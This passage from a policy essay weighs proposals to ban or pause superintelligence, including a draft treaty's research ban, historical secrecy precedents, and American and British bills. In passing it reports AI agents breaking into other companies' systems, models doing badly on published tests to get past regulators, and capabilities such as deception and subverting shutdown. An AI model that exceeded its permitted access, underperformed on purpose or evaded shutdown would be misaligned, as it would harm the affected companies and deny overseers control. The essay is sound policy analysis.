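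That figure is optimistic about what a halt would achieve. The experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, and the treaty's limit of 10^24 operations allows far larger ones, in which such methods yield gains.

Researchers also disagree about how much compute it takes to discover a method. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a guest post published by Epoch AI, reports that discovering the largest past advances took a lot of compute. But *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined 36 improvements used in two open models and found that about half would have been possible with no more than eight H100 GPUs. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 operations, which sixteen H100s could in principle perform in about 40 minutes.

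Barnett counted only experiments in published papers, which leaves out failures and many later tests at larger scale. The compute behind new methods has also been growing about 2.5-fold a year, so a limit might slow future research more than it would have slowed past research. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) argues that models would keep improving even if the world's compute supply froze. A compute limit would probably slow the search for better methods, but it would be unwise to rely on one to end the search.

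### What the draft treaty would forbid

Scher and colleagues therefore add a ban on some research, which they admit is normally a bad idea. They are worried about sudden jumps as well as steady progress. By one estimate the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, nearly two years' progress at the threefold rate. Their draft restricts four kinds of work:

- methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable, or much cheaper to train;
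- ways to train a model across many small sites, or otherwise get around the limits;
- better ways to manufacture AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

The treaty would prohibit some of this work outright and require members to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing it. The rest would be "controlled", meaning it could continue if governments monitored it and let the treaty's technical body review it. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery or climate models, would stay legal as long as it didn't make AI more capable in general.

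A division of the technical body, with a representative from each member country, would decide which category each kind of research belongs to. Its decisions would affect even people with no interest in superintelligence. For example, a team could freely train a small model to read X-rays, but if it discovered a technique that made training any model ten times cheaper, it would have to report the technique to a government agency, which would keep it from spreading.

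The technical body would keep the list of methods allowed in monitored training runs. The list would cover ways of choosing and generating training data. Including data is a sensible precaution because Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better data may account for most of the improvement people attribute to algorithms.

American and Chinese officials could interview researchers who used to work on restricted subjects, with the researchers' own governments observing. They could also track where these people worked and place auditors in former AI companies. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Governments could plausibly keep track of that many people. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions know the basics. A few of them, using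 ordinary computers, might develop a different approach to AI. The treaty would also restrict that approach if it seemed likely to lead to superintelligence.

Some researchers would move to countries that refused to take part, and a government might not let foreign inspectors into a classified programme even if it had nothing to hide. The draft suggests offering researchers other work as well as threatening penalties. After the Soviet Union collapsed, an international centre paid nuclear scientists to do peaceful research. Doing the same for leading AI researchers would cost much more.

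A ban on AI research would seriously restrict scientific freedom. A lecturer could break the law by explaining a new training method to students, and a researcher might not know that a result was forbidden until they found it. Officials would have to judge which ideas "materially advance toward" superintelligence, although nobody knows how to build it.

The ban would also cover some safety research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training, grew partly out of work on alignment, but it also helped make chatbots good enough to sell. If someone proposed it for the first time under the treaty, officials might well prohibit it. The draft lets the technical body make exceptions for safety evaluations, but these may not include research into safer ways to train models.

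Reviewers could classify such work as controlled and let it continue. But they would probably lean towards refusing it, as ethics boards do with medical trials. If they refused too much, alignment research would slow down, and the halt might have to last longer, because the proposal would end it only when that research has succeeded.

### Szilard's embargo

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, tried to keep nuclear research out of the journals before anyone had an atomic bomb. In January 1939, German chemists published evidence that uranium atoms could split. If each splitting atom released neutrons, these could split more atoms in a chain reaction. On 2 February, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, suggesting that physicists might have to keep such results to themselves.

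Joliot-Curie's group found the neutrons and published in March. Szilard and his colleagues held back their own papers and again asked the French to do the same, but the French declined, partly because news of the work had already reached the American press. In April the French published an estimate that each fission released 3.5 neutrons, and the Americans gave up and published too. Within days German scientists were writing to their government about nuclear explosives. Only a few laboratories could do these experiments, and one group's refusal was still enough to defeat the plan to withhold results.

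The embargo took hold in 1940, when much of Europe was at war and physicists were easier to persuade. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, got American journals to send papers on fission to a committee, which asked authors to delay publication. One delayed paper pointed towards what we now call plutonium as a material for bombs. Secrecy about graphite, which can slow neutrons in a reactor, may also have hampered the Germans. Their own measurements wrongly suggested that it was unsuitable, so they relied on scarce heavy water instead, although historians disagree about how much the mistake mattered.

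The embargo on publishing fission research also revealed that the Americans had something to hide. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on fission, correctly concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. The physicists who withheld their results continued their research, and the embargo protected their secret project, whereas a ban on superintelligence would have to prevent secret projects.

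### Secret from birth

After the war, Congress greatly expanded nuclear secrecy. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about how to make nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, unless the government decides to release it. This "born secret" rule applies even to someone who works out the information alone from public sources. Scher and colleagues cite the rule as a precedent for their proposed research ban.

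The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949 despite American secrecy, with help from spies. In the 1960s the American weapons laboratory at Livermore asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information, and they produced a credible design in about three years. Secrecy probably delayed some countries, and details of compact modern warheads remain classified, but the need for plutonium or enriched uranium has been a more reliable obstacle.

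The Supreme Court has never decided whether the rule violates the constitutional protection of free speech. In 1979 the government obtained an order that stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case six months later, after similar information had appeared elsewhere. A similar law on AI would immediately be challenged on the same grounds. It would also affect far more people, because most nuclear weapons research took place in government laboratories, while AI research takes place in companies and universities.

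### Cryptography gets out

Cryptography required no scarce material like plutonium, so anyone with a computer could use a good code. In the early 1970s, mathematicians working for British intelligence discovered public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a key. They kept it secret, but American academics found the idea independently and published it in 1976.

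The following year, an employee of the National Security Agency warned the academics' professional society that publishing such work might violate export law. The government also imposed secrecy orders on some patent applications, and until 1996 its export rules classed much encryption software as a weapon. These measures did not keep the methods in the country. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann released an encryption program called PGP, which soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. His supporters printed the program as a book, because the export rules treated books more leniently, and people overseas scanned the pages back into computers.

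By the late 1990s, banks and online shops needed strong encryption, foreign firms were selling it, and some American judges had ruled that computer code was a form of speech. The US government lifted most of its export controls on encryption in January 2000. The controls had lasted for decades and probably kept encryption weak in many ordinary products, but they did not stop cryptography research or its spread.

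AI methods spread just as easily, and companies want them at least as much. The main difference is that Zimmermann's program ran on a home computer, whereas a better way to train a frontier model is little use without thousands of chips. That difference shrinks as efficiency improves.

### The Lighthill report

Britain once cut back AI research without secrecy or the threat of prison. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to the Science Research Council, which paid for much of the country's academic science, that AI had delivered little of what researchers had promised. He thought many methods worked only on toy problems, because realistic ones had too many possibilities to work through. The council cut most of its AI funding, and research survived at only a few universities.

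AI research continued in other countries, although American funding also tightened. Geoffrey Hinton completed his doctorate at Edinburgh in 1978, moved to California, and in 1986 helped to popularise backpropagation, the method developers still use to train neural networks. Britain had resumed funding AI research in 1983, when the government responded to Japan's ambitious computing programme with one of its own.

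The cuts held for about ten years because funders thought AI didn't work. They reversed the cuts when they saw evidence that it might work and that a competitor believed in it. Advocates of a ban on superintelligence would be asking governments to stop because AI works too well, a position that is much harder to hold when a rival starts spending. A public funding cut would also achieve less today, since private companies pay for most frontier research.

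### When AI systems do the research

In all these cases the researchers were people, whom a government could hire or prosecute. But AI systems now do a growing share of AI research. In their 2025 draft, Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that running existing models could substantially advance progress toward superintelligence. A year later Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development, so that view may be out of date.

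If AI does more of the work, a secret project needs fewer people, so governments would have fewer researchers to monitor but also fewer potential informants. Suppose a project would normally take 500 researchers, each with an independent 1% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is about 99%. If AI lets 50 people do the same work, the chance falls to about 40%.

A leaked or seized model also becomes more valuable if it can do research. Barnett (*The Closing Window*, 2026) notes that the weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte. The largest cluster that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored, sixteen H100s, has 1.28 terabytes of memory, so it could probably run such a model. Barnett adds that nobody can verify that a developer has deleted every copy of a model, because training spreads copies across many chips.

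Inspectors would then have to monitor how people use finished models as well as what they train. A company that runs a model for its customers can record their requests and block those that involve AI research, but someone with a private copy can switch these safeguards off. For this reason, Barnett wants governments to be ready to act before anyone builds a model that can automate AI research.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a more extreme possibility, in which AI systems improve their own software so quickly that hardware limits stop mattering. The evidence that some methods help only at large scale makes this less likely, at least for a small hidden cluster. An AI on 16 chips might think of experiments far faster than it could run them, and the thinking would use the same chips as the experiments. The danger is greater in a large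 data centre that a government has promised to use only for running existing models.

### Whether people can unlearn a method

The methods published so far have not produced superintelligence, so a research ban has to prevent people from discovering whatever is still missing. Critics object that people can't unlearn what they already know. This is true of published methods such as the transformer, which has been public since 2017, but stopping further discoveries doesn't depend on anyone forgetting them. If the published methods would be enough with more compute, limits on chips and training matter more than the research ban.

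People can also know how something is done without being able to do it. In 2025 David Luan, who ran Amazon's AGI laboratory, said there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with an enormous amount of compute to develop a frontier model. Much of their skill is tacit, meaning they learned it by practice and could not fully write it down. An experienced engineer may notice that a training run is going wrong long before a newcomer would.

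Tacit skills can fade. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that if bomb designers stopped working and trained no successors, the world would partly "uninvent" nuclear weapons. In a smaller case, the United States found in the 2000s that it could no longer make Fogbank, a material used in some of its warheads, because the original plant had closed, few records remained and most of the experienced staff had left. Recovering the process took years. A long halt could similarly erode the skills needed for AI research, though a government with enough money and time could presumably recover them.

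AI systems may make that recovery much easier. A model that has helped a company train AI systems for years could retain some of the engineers' skill, and anyone with access to the model could copy it. A new team could then start with the model's help instead of relearning everything, and its main remaining obstacle would be the shortage of chips.

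## Bills to ban superintelligence and the talks between the United States and China

No country has made it illegal to build a superintelligence. In September 2026, American and British legislators introduced bills that would ban building one in their countries and commit their governments to seeking a worldwide ban. The American and Chinese governments agreed that month to hold a dialogue on AI, but neither wants a worldwide ban.

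### What the American bill would forbid

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). On 23 September he and Greg Casar, a Texas congressman, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House). According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill defines superintelligence as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The bill would ban developing or deploying such a system, with no end date.

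The bill would also immediately pause work on AI systems trained with 10^25 operations or more. Work could resume once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Any company that built or sold such systems would then need a charter from the department. Companies would have to submit plans before developing a model and get final approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

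The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Casar says the bill targets recursive self-improvement in particular, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence and the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, according to the sponsors' statement in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Destroying a superintelligence would be of little use if it had already copied itself elsewhere.

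The department would also have to work with the State Department towards international agreements. American policy would be to prevent superintelligence from being built anywhere in the world, using export controls and other means.

### Whether current models would already be illegal

Sanders and Casar narrowed their definition shortly before they introduced the bill. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their one-page summary of 3 September, included any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. That wording would have banned AGI too. More than a fifth of the researchers in the Cybernews survey thought AGI already existed, so a prosecutor could easily have found experts to testify that the ban covered existing systems. The wording of 23 September requires a system to exceed human performance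 in most domains.

The definition still doesn't specify which humans or which domains count. Suppose the department lists 20 kinds of intellectual work, and a model beats the typical adult at 15 of them, the typical professional at 11 and the best specialist at 4. The model is a superintelligence by the first two standards but not by the third. The list matters as much as the standard. If the model beat professionals at three kinds of mathematics and officials merged those into one, it would beat professionals at 9 of 18 kinds of work, which is no longer most.

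It is therefore unclear whether a model that outperforms most people on many tests is already illegal. American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague to tell people what it forbids, and a company facing dissolution would ask them to. The department could reduce the problem by publishing a list of tests, but developers would then have a reason to make their models do badly on those tests.

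The ban on precursor characteristics reaches further. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. This is a good objection, since OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "high" for biology, chemistry and AI self-improvement. A ban on systems that can deceive humans, read literally, would even cover Pluribus, a 2019 poker program that bluffed professional players and cost about $150 to train.

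The sponsors probably don't mean to outlaw poker programs, and the department's power to supervise the removal of capabilities suggests that a company could modify a model instead of scrapping it. But nobody knows how to remove the ability to deceive from a language model without making it much less capable, since a model that can write convincing dialogue for a liar in a play can also write convincing lies.

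### The models above the threshold

The threshold of 10^25 operations is much clearer, but it is old. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that OpenAI used about twice that much to train GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. By June 2025, Epoch had identified more than 30 models above the threshold from 12 developers. The largest training runs of 2025 used about 50 times the threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above it by the end of 2028.

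The pause would affect every leading company's next model, along with many models that nobody considers close to superintelligence. Casar stresses that it would not stop all AI work. A company could still train a model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, or specialised medical systems if they were small enough.

The European Union's AI Act already uses the same threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, and requires the developer to test it, secure it and report serious incidents. Companies that sell in Europe therefore already have to work out which of their models exceed the threshold, and American officials would not have to invent a way of counting operations.

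Better training methods would gradually undermine the compute threshold, as they would any fixed limit. If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, developers could match the largest models of 2025 in about three and a half years without crossing the threshold. If it improves sixfold a year, they could do so in a little over two years.

The length of the pause would depend on the president, who would nominate the department's leaders. The Department of Homeland Security began work in March 2003, little more than three months after Congress created it, but it took over 22 existing agencies. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created in July 2010, had no Senate-confirmed director for three years because senators disagreed about its powers. A president could end the pause early by rushing through weak rules, or prolong it by leaving a few posts empty.

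After the pause, the permanent ban would depend on the vaguer definition and on the department's judgement about which models to approve, so whoever controls the department would decide what the ban prohibits.

### The British bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in September 2026. The campaign group ControlAI drafted it, as Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) reports. The bill defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage British security because it can neutralise, circumvent or subvert the government, the armed forces, the intelligence services or the police. This definition does not compare AI with human intelligence.

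This definition avoids arguments about how intelligent a model is, but no one can safely test whether a system could defeat the British army. It also covers some systems that are not superintelligent. A program that was good only at hacking would qualify if it could disable enough of the state.

The text that ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* sets out before the bill's introduction therefore puts much of the burden on three kinds of precursor:

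- *Resources*, meaning measurable inputs. The Home Secretary would have to list computing power, and the main suppliers would record who used it, how much and for what.
- *Skills*, meaning abilities that suggest a superintelligence is near. The list starts with hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology, in each case without meaningful human control.
- *Accelerants*, meaning research goals that would make superintelligence much easier to build. The list starts with automated AI research.

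It would be a crime to work on an accelerant or to do anything designed to materially improve a precursor skill. Developers would have to filter their training data and avoid rewarding models for such skills. If a model's hacking ability improved by accident, the law would presume that the work had carried a substantial risk, and the developer could be guilty of recklessness if a reasonable person would not have gone ahead. Programming and hacking ability tend to improve together, so training almost any stronger general-purpose model in Britain would be risky.

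Individuals could face up to life in prison. A company could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. A firm with a turnover of £100 billion could therefore be fined up to £10 billion, plus about £14 million for each day the offence continued. The court would also have to order the model forfeited and, normally, destroyed. Inspectors could test a company's system and forbid the company to watch or record the tests, so that it couldn't train its next model to pass them.

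The clause on automated research has a gap, because it applies only if no person has specified or approved the AI's aims and methods before each important stage. A British company that let an AI lead research under supervision, as Anthropic does, might comply by having an employee approve every stage, however quickly. The draft's definition of precursor skills treats token human involvement as no involvement, but the research clause has no such wording.

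An older American bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would create a programme in the Department of Energy to evaluate advanced AI. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed it. The programme would have to assess systems that combine three traits, listed in Legisletter's *S. 2938* and in the table.

| Bill | What makes a system a superintelligence | Would it cover current models? |
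|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar, 3 September summary | Matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of domains, or could disempower humanity | Quite possibly |
| Sanders and Casar, as introduced | Exceeds humans in most domains, or could destroy or disempower humanity | Depends on which humans |
| Hawley and Blumenthal | Matches or exceeds humans in most domains, works autonomously for long periods, and might modify itself to escape control | Less likely, since it needs all three |
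| Sobel | Could seriously damage national security by overcoming the British state | Probably not, but hard to test |

All of these definitions set a much lower threshold than Google DeepMind's. That is sensible because a legal limit is supposed to stop people before they build the dangerous system, though a lower threshold also covers some systems that would have been harmless.

The British bill would apply only to work done substantially in the United Kingdom or directed at work there. Google DeepMind is based in London, but the other leading developers do most of their work elsewhere, and DeepMind's owner could move its largest projects to California. The bill might have more effect as an example to other countries, some of which copied Britain's 14-day limit on embryo research. It would also require the government to seek a treaty and to convene, or help convene, a meeting of ministers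 on the subject every six months.

### The votes

Neither bill is likely to become law soon. The American one is still in committee, which most bills never leave, and it will expire when this Congress ends in early January 2027. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) said the bill was unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. The bill's sponsors want it to be a priority for the Democratic majorities elected in November, which would first have to reintroduce it.

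Those majorities could pass it through the House if Democrats agreed among themselves. In the Senate, opponents can usually block a bill unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to proceed. If it passed both houses, President Trump would almost certainly veto it. To override him, supporters would need two-thirds of those voting in each house, which is 290 representatives and 67 senators if everybody votes. A party with bare majorities of 218 representatives and 51 senators would need another 72 and 16 from the other party. Congress has overridden about 7% of ordinary vetoes.

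Democrats don't agree among themselves either. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, responded on the day the bill was introduced by calling for "basic inspections and safety standards" agreed with China, which fall far short of a ban.

A narrower law has a better chance of passing than a ban. After the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, a Democrat and a Republican proposed that the government monitor how good frontier systems are becoming at AI research, according to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides' *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*. This monitoring would provide the information needed for a later halt. Congress could also attach a restriction to a spending bill the president needs, as it has done every year since 2015 to stop regulators from considering pregnancies with gene-edited embryos. But that method works best for restricting what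 an agency does, and the companies building frontier models don't need an agency's permission.

In Britain, Sobel's proposal is a private member's bill, meaning that an individual MP, rather than the government, introduces it. The House of Commons normally sets aside only 13 Fridays a session for such bills, and a few opponents can use up the time by talking. A handful usually pass each year, nearly all with the government's support.

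### The opponents' case

Trump's objection is that AI is a race. "Whoever wins SI, whoever wins superintelligence wins", he told the UN General Assembly the day before Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, and he said the United States was well ahead of China. He also promised to encourage superintelligence, by which he apparently meant AI in general, because in the same speech he ordered his officials to replace "artificial" with "super" in government documents, on the grounds that "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence would now have to explain that they are not proposing to ban AI in general.

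The race argument is a serious objection to the bill. If the United States pauses and China does not, China's government, which does not answer to voters, still builds superintelligence, perhaps six to 12 months later. American companies lose the time they could have spent on safety while they were ahead. The bill makes this worse by starting the American pause at once and seeking international agreements afterwards, when American negotiators would have little left to offer. Casar acknowledges that people in the tech industry and elsewhere have objected to a mandatory pause at home without an agreement abroad.

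Supporters can reply that Chinese developers learn a good deal from American models, so an American pause would slow them too, though nobody knows by how much. A better reply would be to change the bill so that Congress authorises the pause now, but it takes effect only when China adopts an equivalent one that both sides can check. The United States could then offer its pause in exchange for China's, but it would have to wait for China before pausing.

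*Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution* (Grady and Castro, 2023) argues that fears about a new technology typically rise before people understand it and fade once they do, but that laws passed at the peak of the fear outlive it. The report comes from the Center for Data Innovation, part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that generally opposes restrictions on new technology. The history of recombinant DNA fits this pattern well. But the pattern looks stronger than it is, because people stop calling a fear a panic once it proves justified, as the fear about CFCs did. The bill's sponsors can also now cite real break-ins by AI agents, which nobody could in 2023.

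Some people who fear superintelligence won't support this bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but said that "a more measured approach is necessary". A charter system might also protect the largest companies, which can afford the lawyers, from smaller competitors.

Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, have both publicly endorsed the ban. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), Andrea Miotti of ControlAI argues that governments should act before there is "another warning shot" rather than wait for more evidence.

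### Public opinion

Polls show that most people would like AI companies to slow down, but the numbers depend on the question. In a Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025, 64% thought that superhuman AI should never be developed, or should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable. Only 5% favoured the present course of fast and largely unregulated development. Because the 64% combines support for a permanent ban with support for a pause, it does not show majority support for the permanent part of the Sanders bill.

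A YouGov poll of about 2,300 British adults in January 2025 asked more directly about a ban, and 60% favoured outlawing smarter-than-human AI. ControlAI paid for that poll, and the Future of Life Institute campaigns for a ban. Campaign groups can choose the wording of their polls and have no reason to publish unfavourable results.

Gallup's 2025 survey is less open to that suspicion because its partner was a group concerned mainly with American competitiveness. Gallup asked about 3,100 American adults to choose between keeping rules on AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly, and developing AI quickly, even if that means fewer rules. They favored the first option by 80% to 9%, though rules on data security are much milder than a halt.

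All three polls are more than a year old and were conducted before AI agents broke into other companies' systems, so support may well be higher now. The pollsters did not ask whether the United States should stop if China carried on, which is the choice the bill would present. People who support a ban in a poll may also vote on other issues, such as the price of groceries. Still, politicians seem to think the subject is gaining importance. Several possible 2028 presidential candidates published plans for regulating AI within a few weeks of one another in September.

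### The White House accord

Trump prefers voluntary measures. In June 2026 he signed an order creating a voluntary process for developers to share frontier models with the government before releasing them, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. On 29 September he and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to strengthen their internal controls, bring in an external auditor and set up a board committee on AI risk. The Associated Press described the accord as a promise by the companies to police themselves. Trump calls it "morally binding", but no court could enforce it.

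The accord resembles the way the United States regulates company accounts. A 2002 law, passed after the Enron scandal, requires large firms to report on their internal financial controls and have outside auditors examine them. Executives who wilfully certify false accounts can go to prison for up to 20 years, the same maximum as in the Sanders bill. Jay Clayton, Trump's choice to head a new "Super Intelligence Force", used to run the agency that enforces the 2002 law. If Congress made the accord's terms compulsory, officials and auditors could use that law as a model.

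An auditor checks whether a company follows its own procedures, so a company with excellent procedures could build a superintelligence and pass every audit. The accord sets no limit on capability or training compute, and it does not mention stopping. It is also a promise that may not last, since Anthropic has already withdrawn a much more specific promise to pause.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

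Xi Jinping visited Washington in the week that Sanders and Casar introduced their bill. On 25 September the American government announced that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, Axios reported. China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in a statement a day later, according to The Express Tribune. Washington said that both sides had agreed to the new term, while Beijing said only that it valued Washington's use of it. The American name therefore doesn't mean that the two governments have begun to discuss AI that surpasses human intelligence.

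The dialogue, which commits both governments to talk, is the firmest result so far because both announced it in their own statements. The Shenzhen meeting of 19 November reportedly added an oral understanding on military decisions. This is weaker than a published text because each government can later describe it as it likes, and a successor can ignore it.

A precedent for such an understanding came in November 2024, when President Biden and Xi met in Lima and agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments announced the agreement. Neither had to give anything up, since neither wanted to hand that decision to a machine, and outsiders could not verify compliance. A promise about who makes military decisions restricts how armed forces use AI, but it does not limit how powerful a model a company may train.

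So nothing the two governments have agreed would delay superintelligence by a day.

### Why neither government wants to slow down

Trump's view that the winner takes everything raises the value of building alone in the earlier example of two rivals. There, building alone was worth 10 and stopped being tempting once the risk of catastrophe passed about 9%. If a government thinks the prize is worth 100, building alone remains tempting at any risk below 50%. A president who values the prize this highly is therefore less likely to be deterred by the risk, even if he accepts the experts' estimates of it. Trump gives little sign of accepting them. He told the UN that he would not stifle something bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and he described international control of AI as a "globalist scheme".

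China's government has its own reasons to resist a halt. It is counting on AI for economic growth, and a plan from August 2025 aims for AI devices, agents and similar applications to reach more than 90% penetration by 2030. Chinese companies are also behind American ones, so a halt that kept everyone at their current level would preserve the American lead. The request would also come from the country that restricts China's supply of chips. Chinese leaders talk more readily than Trump about governing AI internationally. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI, but he presented it partly as a way to stop a few countries and companies from keeping the technology to themselves, so it would not naturally become a body for halting AI.

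The American bill could make this worse because it would use export controls to prevent superintelligence abroad, which would look to Beijing just like the controls meant to keep China behind. An offer to relax some of them in exchange for inspections would be more persuasive, but it would be unpopular in Washington, where keeping chips from China has support in both parties.

### What the talks could grow into

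The incident channel is probably the most useful result from September. If an AI agent from one country breaks into a power company in the other, the victim's government will want to know quickly whether it was an attack or an accident. That requires AI companies to tell their own governments first. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, one of the sponsors, says OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover what its agents had done in July.

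A phone line between the American and Chinese governments helps only if the other side answers. When an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the American defence secretary tried to phone his Chinese counterpart, who declined the call.

If the channel works, the governments could add to it without agreeing that superintelligence is dangerous. They might share technical reports after incidents, agree on how to test whether an agent stays inside its permitted limits, or tell each other in advance about unusually large training runs. Each step would give officials practice in exchanging facts they would rather keep secret. Advance notice of training runs would help most with a later halt, because the two governments would have to agree on how to count training compute and would learn how well their intelligence agencies could check what the other side reported.

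Agreeing to a limit would be a much larger step. Both governments would have to believe that the dangers of superintelligence outweigh the benefits, and meetings between officials are unlikely to convince them. An accident might, or results from tests run jointly by scientists from both countries. A halt would also require inspectors in both countries' data centres, as in the draft treaty, and neither government has offered to admit any.

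The United States and the Soviet Union went through something similar after the Cuban missile crisis frightened them both in 1962. They set up a hotline in June 1963 and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests that August, but they did not agree to limit their missiles until 1972, when satellites could count the silos. If AI talks moved at that speed, the first limits would come in about 2035. Lifland and colleagues think AI may well outdo top experts years before then.
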